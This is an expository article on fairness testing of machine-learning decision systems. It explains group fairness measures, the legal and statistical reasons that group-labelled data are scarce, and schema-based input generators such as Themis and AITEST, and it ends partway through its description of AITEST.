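# Generating Test Inputs for Group Fairness When Real-World Data Are Scarce

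## Group fairness measures and what they require of test data

Fairness testing runs a decision-making system on chosen inputs to find out whether it treats people unfairly. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past data. They rank job applicants, score borrowers and estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. Group fairness, one of the two standards testers usually apply, compares rates between groups, such as how often women and men get a loan, or how often a court's risk score wrongly marks black and white defendants as dangerous. To compute these rates, a tester needs many cases, each labelled with the person's group. Organisations often lack these labels or may not share them, and small groups supply too few cases. Researchers have therefore tried to generate test inputs artificially. Whether generated inputs can replace real ones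 depends on what data a group fairness measure uses.

### Pairs and populations

A test input is whatever the tester feeds to the system. For a model that works on tables, it is one row of data, such as a person's age, savings and occupation, and for an image classifier it is a photograph. For a large language model, a system that writes text in reply to text, *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts the prompts as test data. The tester also needs an oracle, the rule that decides whether an output is a failure. A single output, such as one refused loan, cannot show whether a model is unfair. In *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that an ordinary oracle typically judges the output of a single input, while a fairness oracle has to compare people.

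Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar decisions, so a test for it compares two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute such as sex, race or age. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, give the example of a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from age, relationship, class of work and occupation. If changing only the age from 23 to 33 flips the prediction, the tester has found a violation. The test doesn't require real people or their actual incomes.

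One such pair is enough to disprove a claim of individual fairness, however rare such people are in real life. Researchers therefore treat individual testing as a search problem. The datasets in Du and Chen's experiments allow between 9.2 million and about 4 quadrillion distinct rows, and the generator is designed to find as many offending pairs among them as possible. The search does produce some absurd pairs. Chen and colleagues mention a possible loan to a ten-year-old, and *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) lists unrealistic tests and false positives among the method's difficulties. Still, a developer can discard an absurd pair and keep the others.

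A group test, by contrast, needs realistic inputs, because it computes rates over a whole set of people with known group membership and every row affects a rate. If the set is full of ten-year-old borrowers, the test still produces an approval rate, but for a population that does not exist. The set therefore has to resemble the target population, the people on whom the system is or will be used, both overall and within each group.

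### Four measures

Let G be the group label, with values a and b, where b is the group that may be at a disadvantage. Ŷ is the system's decision, and Y is the outcome label, the true answer for the case, such as whether the borrower repays. For both Ŷ and Y, 1 stands for the favourable value.

The statistical parity difference, which other authors call demographic parity difference or demographic disparity, is the favourable-decision rate in group b minus the rate in group a:

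$$\text{SPD} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a)$$

The disparate impact ratio divides the same two rates:

$$\text{DI} = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a)}$$

At parity, the difference between two groups' rates is 0 and the ratio is 1. Away from parity, the two measures can give different impressions of the gap. Approval rates of 6% and 3% have the same ratio as rates of 60% and 30%, but the first pair differs by 3 percentage points and the second by 30.

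Neither formula contains Y. A lender could therefore object that group b gets fewer loans because fewer of its members would repay. The equal opportunity difference meets that objection by looking only at people whose true outcome is favourable, and comparing the share of them that the system approves (the true-positive rate):

$$\text{EOD} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=b) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=a)$$

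The average odds difference brings in the people whose true outcome is unfavourable as well. The share of them that the system nevertheless approves is the false-positive rate, and the measure averages the gap in false-positive rates with the gap in true-positive rates:

$$\text{AOD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\text{FPR}_b - \text{FPR}_a) + (\text{TPR}_b - \text{TPR}_a)\big]$$

This measure averages signed gaps, so a gap of +10 points in one rate and −10 in the other gives zero. A zero therefore does not show that the groups have equal rates.

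| Measure | Value at parity | Inputs with group labels | Outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0 | needed | not needed |
| Disparate impact ratio | 1 | needed | not needed |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0 | needed | needed |
| Average odds difference | 0 | needed | needed |

A tester can easily get a model's decisions by running it on the test inputs, so statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio need only inputs and group labels. Equal opportunity difference and average odds difference also need outcome labels, which running the model does not produce. A tester who invents a borrower to compute either one must also invent whether that borrower repays. Measures that need outcome labels are common in the literature. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, counted the measures in 95 studies and found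 average odds difference (with its close relatives) in 26, statistical parity difference in 25, equal opportunity difference in 24 and disparate impact in 13.

Chen and colleagues note that IBM's AIF360 toolkit offers over 70 fairness measures, and that many fairness measures cannot all hold at once. They also note that requiring a gap of exactly zero between groups is too strict for any real system. Testers either set a tolerance, which is hard to justify, or run a significance test. A permutation test, for example, randomly reshuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one.

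### A loan model that never uses the group

*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank whose model assesses applicants by savings and occupation. The model does not use race as an input, but the bank wants to know whether the model still disadvantages some racial groups. A simplified version of this example is enough to show how the measures behave.

Suppose groups a and b are equal in size, and 60% of people in a and 30% in b have high savings. A model approves exactly those with high savings and does not use group membership as an input. Its approval rates are therefore 60% for a and 30% for b. The statistical parity difference is 0.30 − 0.60, or −30 percentage points, and the disparate impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.5.

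An individual fairness test finds no violations in this model. Since the group is not an input, two applicants who differ only in their group have identical inputs and always get the same decision, so no search can find a pair that is treated differently. This happens in practice. Chen and colleagues describe Amazon's same-day delivery service, which in 2016 turned out to disfavour neighbourhoods with many Black residents. Its model did not use race explicitly, but it did use the zip code, which correlated strongly with race.

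Conversely, *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (2026) repeats an old warning that a system can satisfy statistical parity while plainly discriminating against individuals. Suppose a different bank openly uses the group label, approving every high saver in b and rejecting half the high savers in a. Both groups have an approval rate of 30%, so the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. Yet some applicants in group a are refused loans that identical applicants in group b would get.

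Back to the original model. Its approval rate in a group g breaks into two factors, summed over the possible inputs x:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g) = \sum_x P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid x)\, P(x \mid G=g)$$

A tester can find P(Ŷ=1 | x) by querying the model, but P(x | G=g) depends on the population and has to be learned from data about it. Here x is just savings, so the sum for group a is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4. If the bank used the same model in a town where 45% of each group has high savings, the difference would be 0. In a third town where b is the richer group, it could be +30. A group measure is therefore a property of a model and a population together, and a reported disparity of 30 points is incomplete unless the population is named. A pair of inputs that violates an individual fairness test, however, does so in every town.

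A tester therefore needs savings and group recorded for the same applicants, or at least a good estimate of how the two go together, which statisticians call their joint distribution. Knowing only how many applicants have high savings and how many belong to each group is not enough. In the loan example, 45% of applicants have high savings and half belong to each group. Those figures are compatible with every applicant in b being a low saver and 90% of a being high savers, or with the exact reverse, so the statistical parity difference could lie anywhere from −90 to +90 points. The test set must include the group label even though the model must not receive it as an input. Ramineni and colleagues note that outside auditors also need the joint distribution of a bank model's inputs and the protected attribute, even if they can query the model freely.

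The loan example so far has no outcome labels, and the equal opportunity difference is undefined without them. If all high savers repay and all low savers default in both groups, the model approves every good borrower and no bad one, so the equal opportunity and average odds differences are both 0. If instead 80% of high savers and 40% of low savers in each group would repay, group a contains 640 people who would repay, of whom the model approves 480, or 75%. Group b contains 520, of whom it approves 240, or 46%. The equal opportunity difference is then about −29 points. The false-positive rates are 33% in a and 12.5% in b, so the average odds difference is about −25 points. Both measures change even though the model, the applicants and the approvals stay the same, because both depend on who would repay. A lender rarely learns this about the people it refused.

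Chance also affects the measured differences, especially when one group is small. In the loan example, with 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the statistical parity difference (the typical distance between a sample's estimate and the true value) is about 2 percentage points. With 1,000 people in group a and only 50 in group b, it is nearly 7. The equal opportunity difference has a larger standard error on the same sample because it uses only the people who would repay.

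### Where the work on generating inputs went

Chen and colleagues surveyed 100 papers and found that nearly all the techniques for generating test inputs served individual fairness, even though group tests require much more of their data. The papers themselves were evenly split, with 46% on group fairness, 46% on individual fairness and 8% on both. Chen and colleagues began gathering them in March 2023, starting from 7,674 search hits and following citations in both directions. They also sent a draft to the researchers whose work it described, for checking, and added eight papers suggested in the replies.

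Their list has about fifty entries, six of which name statistical parity. Two of the six describe a single tool, Themis, which fills in attribute values at random, and two describe a single method, TestSGD, which makes small changes to existing training data. The other two concern text. A few more entries compare groups on measures other than approval rates. AequeVox, a tool for testing speech recognition, distorts recordings and checks whether the error rate rises more for some groups of speakers than others. It needs existing recordings whose speakers' groups the tester already knows.

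Chen and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the availability of data. Real pairs of people who differ only in a protected attribute are very hard to find, so researchers who want them have to make them. For group fairness, researchers could compare the groups in real data. This is a convincing account of what researchers did, but a less convincing reason for others to accept the imbalance, because the real data came mostly from a few public datasets. In Nepomuceno and Petrillo's count, 48 of 95 studies used Adult Census Income, 37 used German Credit (1,000 applicants) and 30 used COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records from one county in Florida. These datasets work well for comparing methods, but a bank cannot use them to measure its own disparity, which depends partly on the population it serves. At the end of their survey, Chen and colleagues list the design of test inputs specifically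 for group fairness as a research opportunity, because real data are not always easy to obtain and little work exists.

Later surveys leave this picture mostly unchanged. Nepomuceno and Petrillo, who updated their search in September 2025, class 56 of their 95 studies under group fairness and 36 under individual fairness, so group fairness now gets, if anything, more attention. Yet of the 13 studies they class as testing and verification methods, only one is also on their group fairness list, and it is about monitoring. This count is rough, because they file some generators under other headings, such as tools. *Software Unfairness Detection in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2026) maps 67 studies, of which 42% define fairness by groups, 27% define it by individuals, and 25% test with synthetic data. But the reason it gives for using synthetic data is to avoid the historical bias in real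 records, which is a different problem from having no group labels. Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues (2026), in *Software Fairness*, cover 164 publications, and the gaps they highlight, such as intersectional fairness (which concerns combinations of attributes like race and sex), do not include input generation for groups. However, that survey first appeared in 2022, so despite its 2026 date it is weak evidence about recent work.

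Du and Chen still define the goal of fairness testing as finding as many individual violations as possible. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) observes that input-generating methods mainly report that discriminatory cases exist, without quantifying disparities between groups. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) calls group fairness "relatively easy to measure". This is true only for someone who already has a labelled sample of the relevant people. With that sample, calculating the statistical parity difference only requires subtracting one group's rate from another's. Ramineni and colleagues addressed the case where no such sample exists, and as of July 2025 they knew of no earlier fairness testing work that had tried to build one by combining separate datasets.

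## Why data with group labels are hard to obtain

A tester who wants to compute a group measure may lack suitable data for four reasons. The organisation may never have recorded its applicants' groups. It may hold complete, labelled records that the tester is not allowed to read. The tester may have access to the records but find only a handful of people from group b. Or the records may cover people unlike those the system will assess, or leave out what later happened to the people they describe. Each problem needs a different remedy. Collecting more unlabelled records will not help a bank that already has a million of them, and access to a hospital's files will not give an auditor enough data if only twelve patients are from a minority.

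### Labels nobody recorded

European Union law makes some group labels much harder to record than others. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. An annotated text of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* lists the categories: race and ethnicity, political views, religion and similar beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data that identify a person. Sex and age are not on the list, so an employer who follows the GDPR's ordinary rules can record both and compare how its hiring software treats men and women, but often cannot do the same for ethnic groups.

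The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, made an exception for fairness testing. Its Article 10(5) let developers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring and credit scoring, process special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* (2026). The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems they did not build, and the developers and users of AI systems outside the high-risk class. The legislators give the example of software that scores applications for public permits.

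An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet several conditions. The first is that bias detection "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data", and the organisation must keep a written record of why other data would not do. So a company that wants to record ethnicity for a fairness test must first explain why synthetic data would fail. Article 4a gives no standard for deciding whether they would. Failure is also hard to prove, because the obvious way to show that synthetic data give the wrong disparity is to compare them with real labelled data, which the company does not yet have. The organisation must also delete the special-category data once it has corrected the bias, and it must not give other parties access to them. Read literally, the access rule prevents it from handing the labels to an outside auditor.

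As of late 2026, organisations can already use the exception, but those it newly covers have no obligation under Article 4a to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have one, but the Omnibus moved their deadlines to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. In January, the EU's data-protection bodies recommended limiting processing under the exception to what is strictly necessary, National Law Review (2026) reports, and the final text keeps that limit. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the EU's legislators at the start of July, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

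US credit law limits which group labels lenders can collect. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements it through Regulation B. Under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is home loans, for which many lenders must collect ethnicity, race and sex. A bank may therefore know the race of most of its mortgage applicants but almost none of its credit-card applicants.

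Some lenders must also collect these details about the owners of small businesses that apply for credit. A 2026 revision limited this requirement to lenders that make at least 1,000 such loans a year, up from 100, though Mondaq's *CFPB Issues Final Section 1071 Rule on Small Business Lending Data Collection* cites the agency's estimate that these lenders still account for 92 to 93 percent of the volume. They do not have to comply until 2028, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Revised Section 1071 Rule* (2026).

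Under another exception in Regulation B, a lender may ask applicants about race and sex as part of a voluntary "self-test" of its own compliance, provided it tells them that they need not answer. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, a self-test has to create information that the lender could not have derived from its loan files, so sending fictitious applicants to a branch counts but a statistical analysis of existing files does not. If the lender corrects any likely violation it finds, the results of a self-test are privileged, which means that government agencies and applicants cannot use them to prove a violation of the Act. This privilege does not cover a lender's calculation of statistical parity from its own files. The official commentary allows for new methods of testing, but its examples are people posing as applicants, and it does not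 discuss running generated rows through a credit model.

Federal law also gives lenders less reason to measure group disparities than it did a year ago. In a final rule published in April, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB took the position that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims, which challenge neutral policies that fall more heavily on one group. The model that approves high savers, from the loan example, is such a policy. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws are unchanged. The effects should be largest for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Lenders may not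 ask about race for most of these loans, so disparities are hard to measure, and ignoring them now carries less risk under federal law.

Law accounts for only part of the shortage. Holstein and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 people who worked on machine-learning products and surveyed 267 more. They found that many teams lacked the individual-level demographic data that most published auditing methods relied on. Andrus and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 practitioners, ranging from those with no personal data at all to those legally required to collect demographics. The interviewees worried about how to define the categories, what counts as meaningful consent, and whether a private company should be guessing anyone's race. Madaio and colleagues (2022) interviewed 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, and collecting suitable datasets was again among the main difficulties.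 Such interviews can identify obstacles but are a poor measure of how common each one is, and these were conducted before the recent legal changes.

*Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes ten approaches for organisations that lack demographic data. These include asking people for their group, inferring it from clues such as names and addresses, joining records to a dataset that has the labels, looking for clusters of people with bad outcomes without naming any group, and using synthetic data. Bogen argues that missing demographic data is not an insurmountable barrier and does not excuse careless collection. But the barrier can be overcome only if the tester accepts that some of these methods measure something other than how a system treats each group. For instance, comparing zip codes can reveal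 that a recommendation system promotes less content from mostly Black neighbourhoods, but, as Bogen acknowledges, it cannot show directly whether the system is biased against Black users.

### Data the tester may not see

Even when an organisation has the labels, an outside tester needs permission to use them. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how seldom auditors get permission on useful terms. European laws require some audits of online platforms, but they mostly leave out the systems that public services use to make decisions about people. Without a legal standard for what an auditor should receive, the audited organisation largely decides. Auditors end up with small samples, files that lack some of the model's inputs, or no individual records. Corporate pressure led the non-profit AlgorithmWatch to end an investigation into the algorithms of Meta's Instagram.

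Zaccour and colleagues tested how much restricted access matters by simulating audits of two models, one that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and one that predicts whether people have healthcare coverage. The simulated auditor estimated the gaps between groups from summary statistics, from individual records with the model's outputs, or from individual records without them. Although this is about the simplest task an auditor can have, common ways of protecting individual records, such as anonymising them or sharing only the minimum, could strongly increase the error in the estimates. The simulation does not measure how often real auditors get such poor data.

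In principle, an auditor needs only four counts for each group: people approved who repaid, people approved who defaulted, people refused who would have repaid, and people refused who would have defaulted. All four measures from the loan example can be calculated from the eight counts for the two groups, and none of these counts could be used to identify anyone unless it was very small. But the auditor then has to trust the organisation's arithmetic, its choice of groups and its choice of which applicants to count. Checking any of these requires the records themselves, or perhaps a privacy-protected copy of them.

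Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation may release low-quality data and claim to be transparent while hiding its disparities. A small sample would serve this purpose well, because an auditor will often have to report that the gap between groups is not statistically significant, even when it is large.

### Too few people in a group

The arithmetic behind small samples is simple. If a system approves a share p of the n people in a group, the 95% interval around that share is approximately

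$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Take a file of 1,000 records in which 3% of the people belong to group b. That is 30 people. If the system approves 30% of them, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or about 16 percentage points. The group's true approval rate could plausibly be anything from 14% to 46%. (The formula is rough for so few people. The Wilson interval, a standard refinement for small samples, runs from 17% to 48%, which is no more useful.)

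To narrow the margin to 5 points, the tester needs 1.96² × 0.21 / 0.05² people from the group, or about 323. Because the group makes up 3% of the file, this requires about 10,800 records. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so reducing it to less than a third of its width requires almost eleven times as many people.

Extra records from the larger group barely reduce the margin of error. If the other 970 people belong to group a and the system approves 60% of them, the statistical parity difference is −30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points. Adding a million more people from group a would only lower the margin to about 16, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 30 people in group b. So a bank with a very large number of customers can still be unable to measure its treatment of a small minority.

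Equal opportunity difference is even harder to estimate because it uses only the people who would repay. In the earlier version of the loan example, where some low savers would repay, that is 52% of group b, or about 16 of the 30 people. The model approves 46% of them, and with 16 people the margin of error on that figure is about 24 points.

Data become scarcer when the tester combines several attributes, for example to check whether a system disadvantages older women of a particular race. For the table, we assume that half of group b are women, its members fall evenly into four age bands, and the approval rate is 30% in every subgroup.

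| Group | Share of records | People in 1,000 records | 95% margin | Records needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group b | 3% | 30 | 16 points | 10,800 |
| Women in b | 1.5% | 15 | 23 points | 21,500 |
| Women in b in one age band | 0.375% | about 4 | too few to estimate | 86,100 |

Real groups do not divide this evenly. If only a tenth of the women in b are in the oldest band, the tester needs about 215,000 records to reach the same precision for them. Combining attributes also increases the number of comparisons. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations. If the tester runs a separate test on each at the usual 5% level, about two will show a significant gap by chance even when the system treats everyone alike. Correcting for these chance results requires still more data.

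New York City's rules for auditing hiring software include an exception for when data are scarce. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The audit reports impact ratios, a form of the disparate impact ratio that compares every group with the one the tool selects most often. An auditor normally has to use historical data, meaning data from real use of the tool. The rule allows other data, which it calls test data, only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, as quoted by the law firm Ogletree.

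The rule sets few limits on the test data that may replace historical data. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* reproduces the rule's text, which defines test data as any data in a bias audit that is not historical data. This definition covers both records borrowed from elsewhere and wholly invented applicants. According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023), the employer must explain in its published summary why it did not use historical data and how the test data were obtained or created. This disclosure lets readers see what kind of audit it was, but it is a much weaker requirement than having to show that the test data resemble real applicants.

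New York City accepts invented applicants in an audit but, oddly, not real applicants with estimated labels. The auditor must state how many people the tool assessed whose category is unknown, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *NYC Publishes Final Rule on Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools*. The department also tells employers in its guidance not to infer or impute missing demographics. Test data therefore seem to be the main option for an employer with thousands of applicants but few recorded races.

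Armstrong Teasdale also describes an exemption for small groups: an auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. A share is the wrong basis for this threshold, because precision depends on the number of people in the group. An auditor with 100,000 applicants may leave out a group of 1,900, even though the margin of error on its selection rate would be only about 2 percentage points, while an auditor with 150 applicants must include a group of three. Some of the city's sample tables contain groups as small as four people, and JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* advises readers to view such ratios cautiously. The employer must still publish the size and selection rate of any group the auditor leaves out, so readers can calculate its ratio anyway.

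### The wrong people, or no outcomes

A large, fully labelled dataset can still be useless for a particular test if it describes the wrong population. Under New York's rule, according to Inside Privacy, an employer that has never used a tool may rely on an audit of other employers' historical data. But the disparity between groups depends on who applies, as the loan model's different results in different towns showed. An audit based on applicants for warehouse jobs may be of very little use for predicting how the tool will rank applicants to a law firm.

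Researchers have the same problem with the three public datasets they use most: Adult Census Income, German Credit and COMPAS. Ramineni and colleagues list the sizes after cleaning as 45,222 people for Adult (32.5% women), 5,278 for COMPAS (about 60% black and 40% white defendants) and 1,000 for German Credit (31% labelled female). As researchers usually divide these datasets, the smallest group is therefore the roughly 310 people labelled female in German Credit. At a 30% approval rate, a group of that size has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A group making up 3% of the records would need a file of 10,800 to reach the same margin. Testing a method on these datasets therefore doesn't show whether it works for a small minority, unless the researchers deliberately removed people to create one.

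The datasets are also old. Adult comes from 1994 US census data, and its standard task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, which was a much higher income then than it is now. *Retiring Adult* (2021) showed that the measured disparity depends heavily on this threshold, and Ding and colleagues built replacement datasets from more recent census surveys. The COMPAS assessments date from 2013 and 2014.

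German Credit is the worst of the three. Its loans date from 1973 to 1975, and the statistician Ulrike Grömping reported in 2019 that the documentation most researchers had relied on was wrong. The dataset has no separate column for sex, so researchers infer it from a combined code for sex and marital status. The 31% "female" figure comes from one value of that code, which covers single men as well as women who are or have been married. Many published results on fairness to women in German Credit therefore compare two groups that both contain men. The mistake went unnoticed for years in one of the field's standard datasets, which suggests that testers should check where a group label came from before they trust a disparity computed with it.

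Outcome labels also have problems. In COMPAS, the outcome is whether the police arrested someone again within two years, not whether the person committed another crime. If the police watch one group more closely, its members will look more dangerous than they are, and the false-positive rates will be wrong even though every recorded arrest happened. German Credit contains only loans that the bank granted and deliberately over-represents defaults, so it doesn't show whether the people the bank refused would have repaid or how common default was.

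The missing outcomes of refused applicants can make equal opportunity difference almost impossible to determine. In the loan example with 1,000 people in each group, the bank approves 300 people in group b, and 240 of them repay. It never learns how many of the 700 it refused would have repaid. Its true-positive rate for b, the share of good borrowers it approved, is 100% if none of them would have repaid and 26% (240 out of 940) if all of them would have. In group a, where the bank approves 600 people and 480 repay, the same reasoning gives a rate between 55% and 100%. The equal opportunity difference could therefore be anywhere from about −74 to +45 points, although the bank knows every applicant's group and has complete records of every loan it made.

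## Generating inputs from a description of the input space

The simplest way to get test inputs without collecting personal data is to generate them from a schema, which is a description of the fields a system accepts. In the loan model's schema, savings can be high or low, and the group can be a or b. A generator picks a value for each field at random. Every row has a correct group label because the generator assigned it, and the tester can have as many members of group b as the test requires. But a schema does not record how the fields are related in the target population, and the statistical parity difference depends on that relationship.

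### Themis

The best-known tool of this kind is Themis, which Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) introduced in *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination*. The tester supplies a program, a schema, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. Themis only needs to run the program, so the tester doesn't have to know how the program works.

Themis computes two scores. For the group discrimination score, it estimates the rate of favourable decisions for every combination of the chosen attributes' values and subtracts the lowest rate from the highest. A loan program that approves 23% of green people and 65% of purple people scores 0.42. With only two groups, this score is the absolute value of the statistical parity difference. The causal discrimination score is the share of inputs for which changing only the chosen attributes flips the decision, so it measures individual fairness.

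Most schemas allow far too many inputs to run them all, so Themis estimates the group score from a sample:

1. It sets the chosen attributes to one combination of values, such as "female", and draws every other field uniformly at random from its valid values.
2. It runs the program on that input and updates p, the share of favourable decisions so far.
3. After a minimum number of inputs r, it computes the margin of error, z√(p(1−p)/r), where z depends on the confidence level. It stops when the margin falls below the tester's limit.
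4. It repeats this for every other combination, then subtracts the lowest rate from the highest.

Estimating a group's approval rate to within 5 points at 99% confidence takes about 660 inputs if the rate is 50%. That margin applies to each group's rate. The score is the difference between two rates, so its margin is wider, at about 7 points.

Themis can also search for every set of attributes whose score exceeds a threshold. A schema with 13 fields has 8,191 possible sets, but Themis can skip many of them. Suppose sex alone gives a score of 0.8. Dividing men and women further by race cannot lower the score, because the rate for men is an average of the rates for their racial subgroups. At least one subgroup of men must be at or above the average for men, and at least one subgroup of women must be at or below the average for women. Themis therefore tests single attributes first, then pairs,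 and so on, and skips any set that contains a smaller set already over the threshold.

In a search for sets with scores of at least 75%, this pruning reduced the number of tests for the group score by a factor of 2,849 on average. A few extreme cases dominate that average. For one system the number fell from about 7 million to 672, while for others it barely changed. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was 151.

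Galhotra and colleagues tried Themis on 20 decision programs trained on Adult Census Income or German Credit. Eight were ordinary machine-learning models, and the other twelve came from four methods designed to prevent discrimination. One of the twelve, a decision tree trained to be fair by sex, had a group score of 0.5% for sex. Changing the sex flipped its decision on 11.3% of inputs, but the group score was low because the tree favoured women in some cases and men in others. The same tree had a group score of 36.6% for race. Most of the ordinary models scored lower than the ones designed for fairness, and Galhotra and colleagues concluded there was no clear evidence that the fairness methods did better.

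### What random inputs miss

The loan model shows how such scores can be wrong. If a generator assigns high or low savings by coin toss, independently of group, half of each group has high savings. The model then approves 50% of each group, so the measured gap is 0 instead of −30 points. Drawing more inputs only makes the estimate of zero more precise. Replacing the coin toss with the true overall share of high savers, 45%, doesn't help because the model then approves 45% of each group.

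The same thing happens with any model that does not use the group. Let x stand for all the other fields. If the generator draws x independently of the group, the statistical parity difference becomes

$$\text{SPD} = \sum_x \big[P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid x, G=b) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid x, G=a)\big]\, P(x)$$

The expression in square brackets compares applicants who are identical except for their group. If the model ignores the group, the expression is zero for every x, and so is the sum. Random inputs can therefore reveal direct use of the group attribute, but not disparity that arises through features correlated with it.

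Galhotra and colleagues prove a theorem with the same consequence, although they present it as an opportunity for further pruning. It states that over the full input space the group score can never exceed the causal score. A model that ignores the group has a causal score of zero, so its group score must be zero too. (In seven of their published comparisons, the estimated group score is in fact the higher of the two, by up to 1.7 points. Sampling error is the likely reason.)

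Random inputs can also show a disparity that the real population does not have. The bank that approves every high saver in group b but only half of those in group a has real approval rates of 30% in both groups. On random inputs, it approves 50% of b and 25% of a, a gap of +25 points. Some fairness methods equalise approval rates on real data in roughly this way, by compensating for differences between the groups' features. Themis would count that compensation as discrimination, which may partly explain why the models designed for fairness did worse than the ordinary ones.

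To account for correlations, Galhotra and colleagues define "apparent discrimination" as a score computed over a subset of the possible inputs, such as those that resemble a bank's customers. In their example, older people have higher incomes and savings on average, so a program that looks only at income and savings approves them more often. Themis can compute apparent discrimination if the tester supplies suitable inputs or an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. It gives no confidence level for this score, because the result is only as accurate as the profile. Galhotra and colleagues did not evaluate this mode, and a tester with no group-labelled data has no profile to supply.

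Testing the whole input space can still be useful because current customers may include very few people of a certain kind, and a program could treat them badly without visibly affecting its overall rates. A random test gives such people as much weight as anyone else. But many lenders' models do not take race as an input, so Themis cannot vary it when testing them.

Group fairness is still worth testing separately, even though Du and Chen cite earlier findings that individual fairness can correlate with it. A correlation across many models is weak evidence about any one of them, and the loan model is a clear exception.

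### Impossible people

Drawing each field separately also produces people who could not exist, such as ten-year-old borrowers. To keep them from inflating the count of violations, *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding domain rules, for example that nobody below a certain age is married.

Generated inputs that describe impossible applicants change the rates in a group fairness test. Suppose a loan test has the right mix of savings within each group, except that a fifth of the rows in each group are children, whom the model always refuses. The approval rates fall from 60% and 30% to 48% and 24%. The statistical parity difference shrinks from −30 to −24 points, while the disparate impact ratio stays at 0.5. If the model has no rule about children and its training data included none, its decisions about them are arbitrary,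 and both measures could move in either direction.

In *TestSGD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran Themis on a model trained on German Credit. The two groups whose rates differed most, by 17.1 points, were women in their eighties and males aged 10 to 19. The oldest applicant in German Credit is 75, so the dataset contains no women in their eighties.

Rules can remove such rows, but they only determine which people are possible, not how common each kind is. All four combinations of savings and group in the loan example are possible, so no such rule could restore the missing 30 points.

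Matching the real frequencies of each separate field is not enough either, because it can lose the correlations between fields. *Synthetic Data for Social Good* (Howe, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2017) describes DataSynthesizer, a tool that produces artificial versions of private datasets. Its "independent attribute mode" counts how often each value occurs in a real column, adds some noise for privacy, and draws new values from the result. In their example, marital status and relationship are moderately correlated in the original data but almost uncorrelated in the output. Another mode preserves correlations but needs enough real data to estimate them. Howe and colleagues recommend the independent mode when there is too little.

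### AITEST and constraints learned from data

*Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Saha, Aggarwal and Hans, 2021) describes AITEST, a framework from IBM Research that learns the constraints from the model's training data, so the tester doesn't have to write them. For a column of categories, AITEST records how often each value occurs. For a column of numbers, it records the range and tries to fit five standard distributions, such as the normal and the uniform. It then looks for associations between columns, such as how salaries are distributed at each level of education.

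These associations form a graph, with an arrow from each source column to the column that depends on it. If the arrows form a loop, AITEST deletes the least reliable one. It then generates each column after the columns it depends on. For example, it might generate education from sex and age group, then salary from education. The tester can override any constraint, for instance to get equal numbers of men and women.

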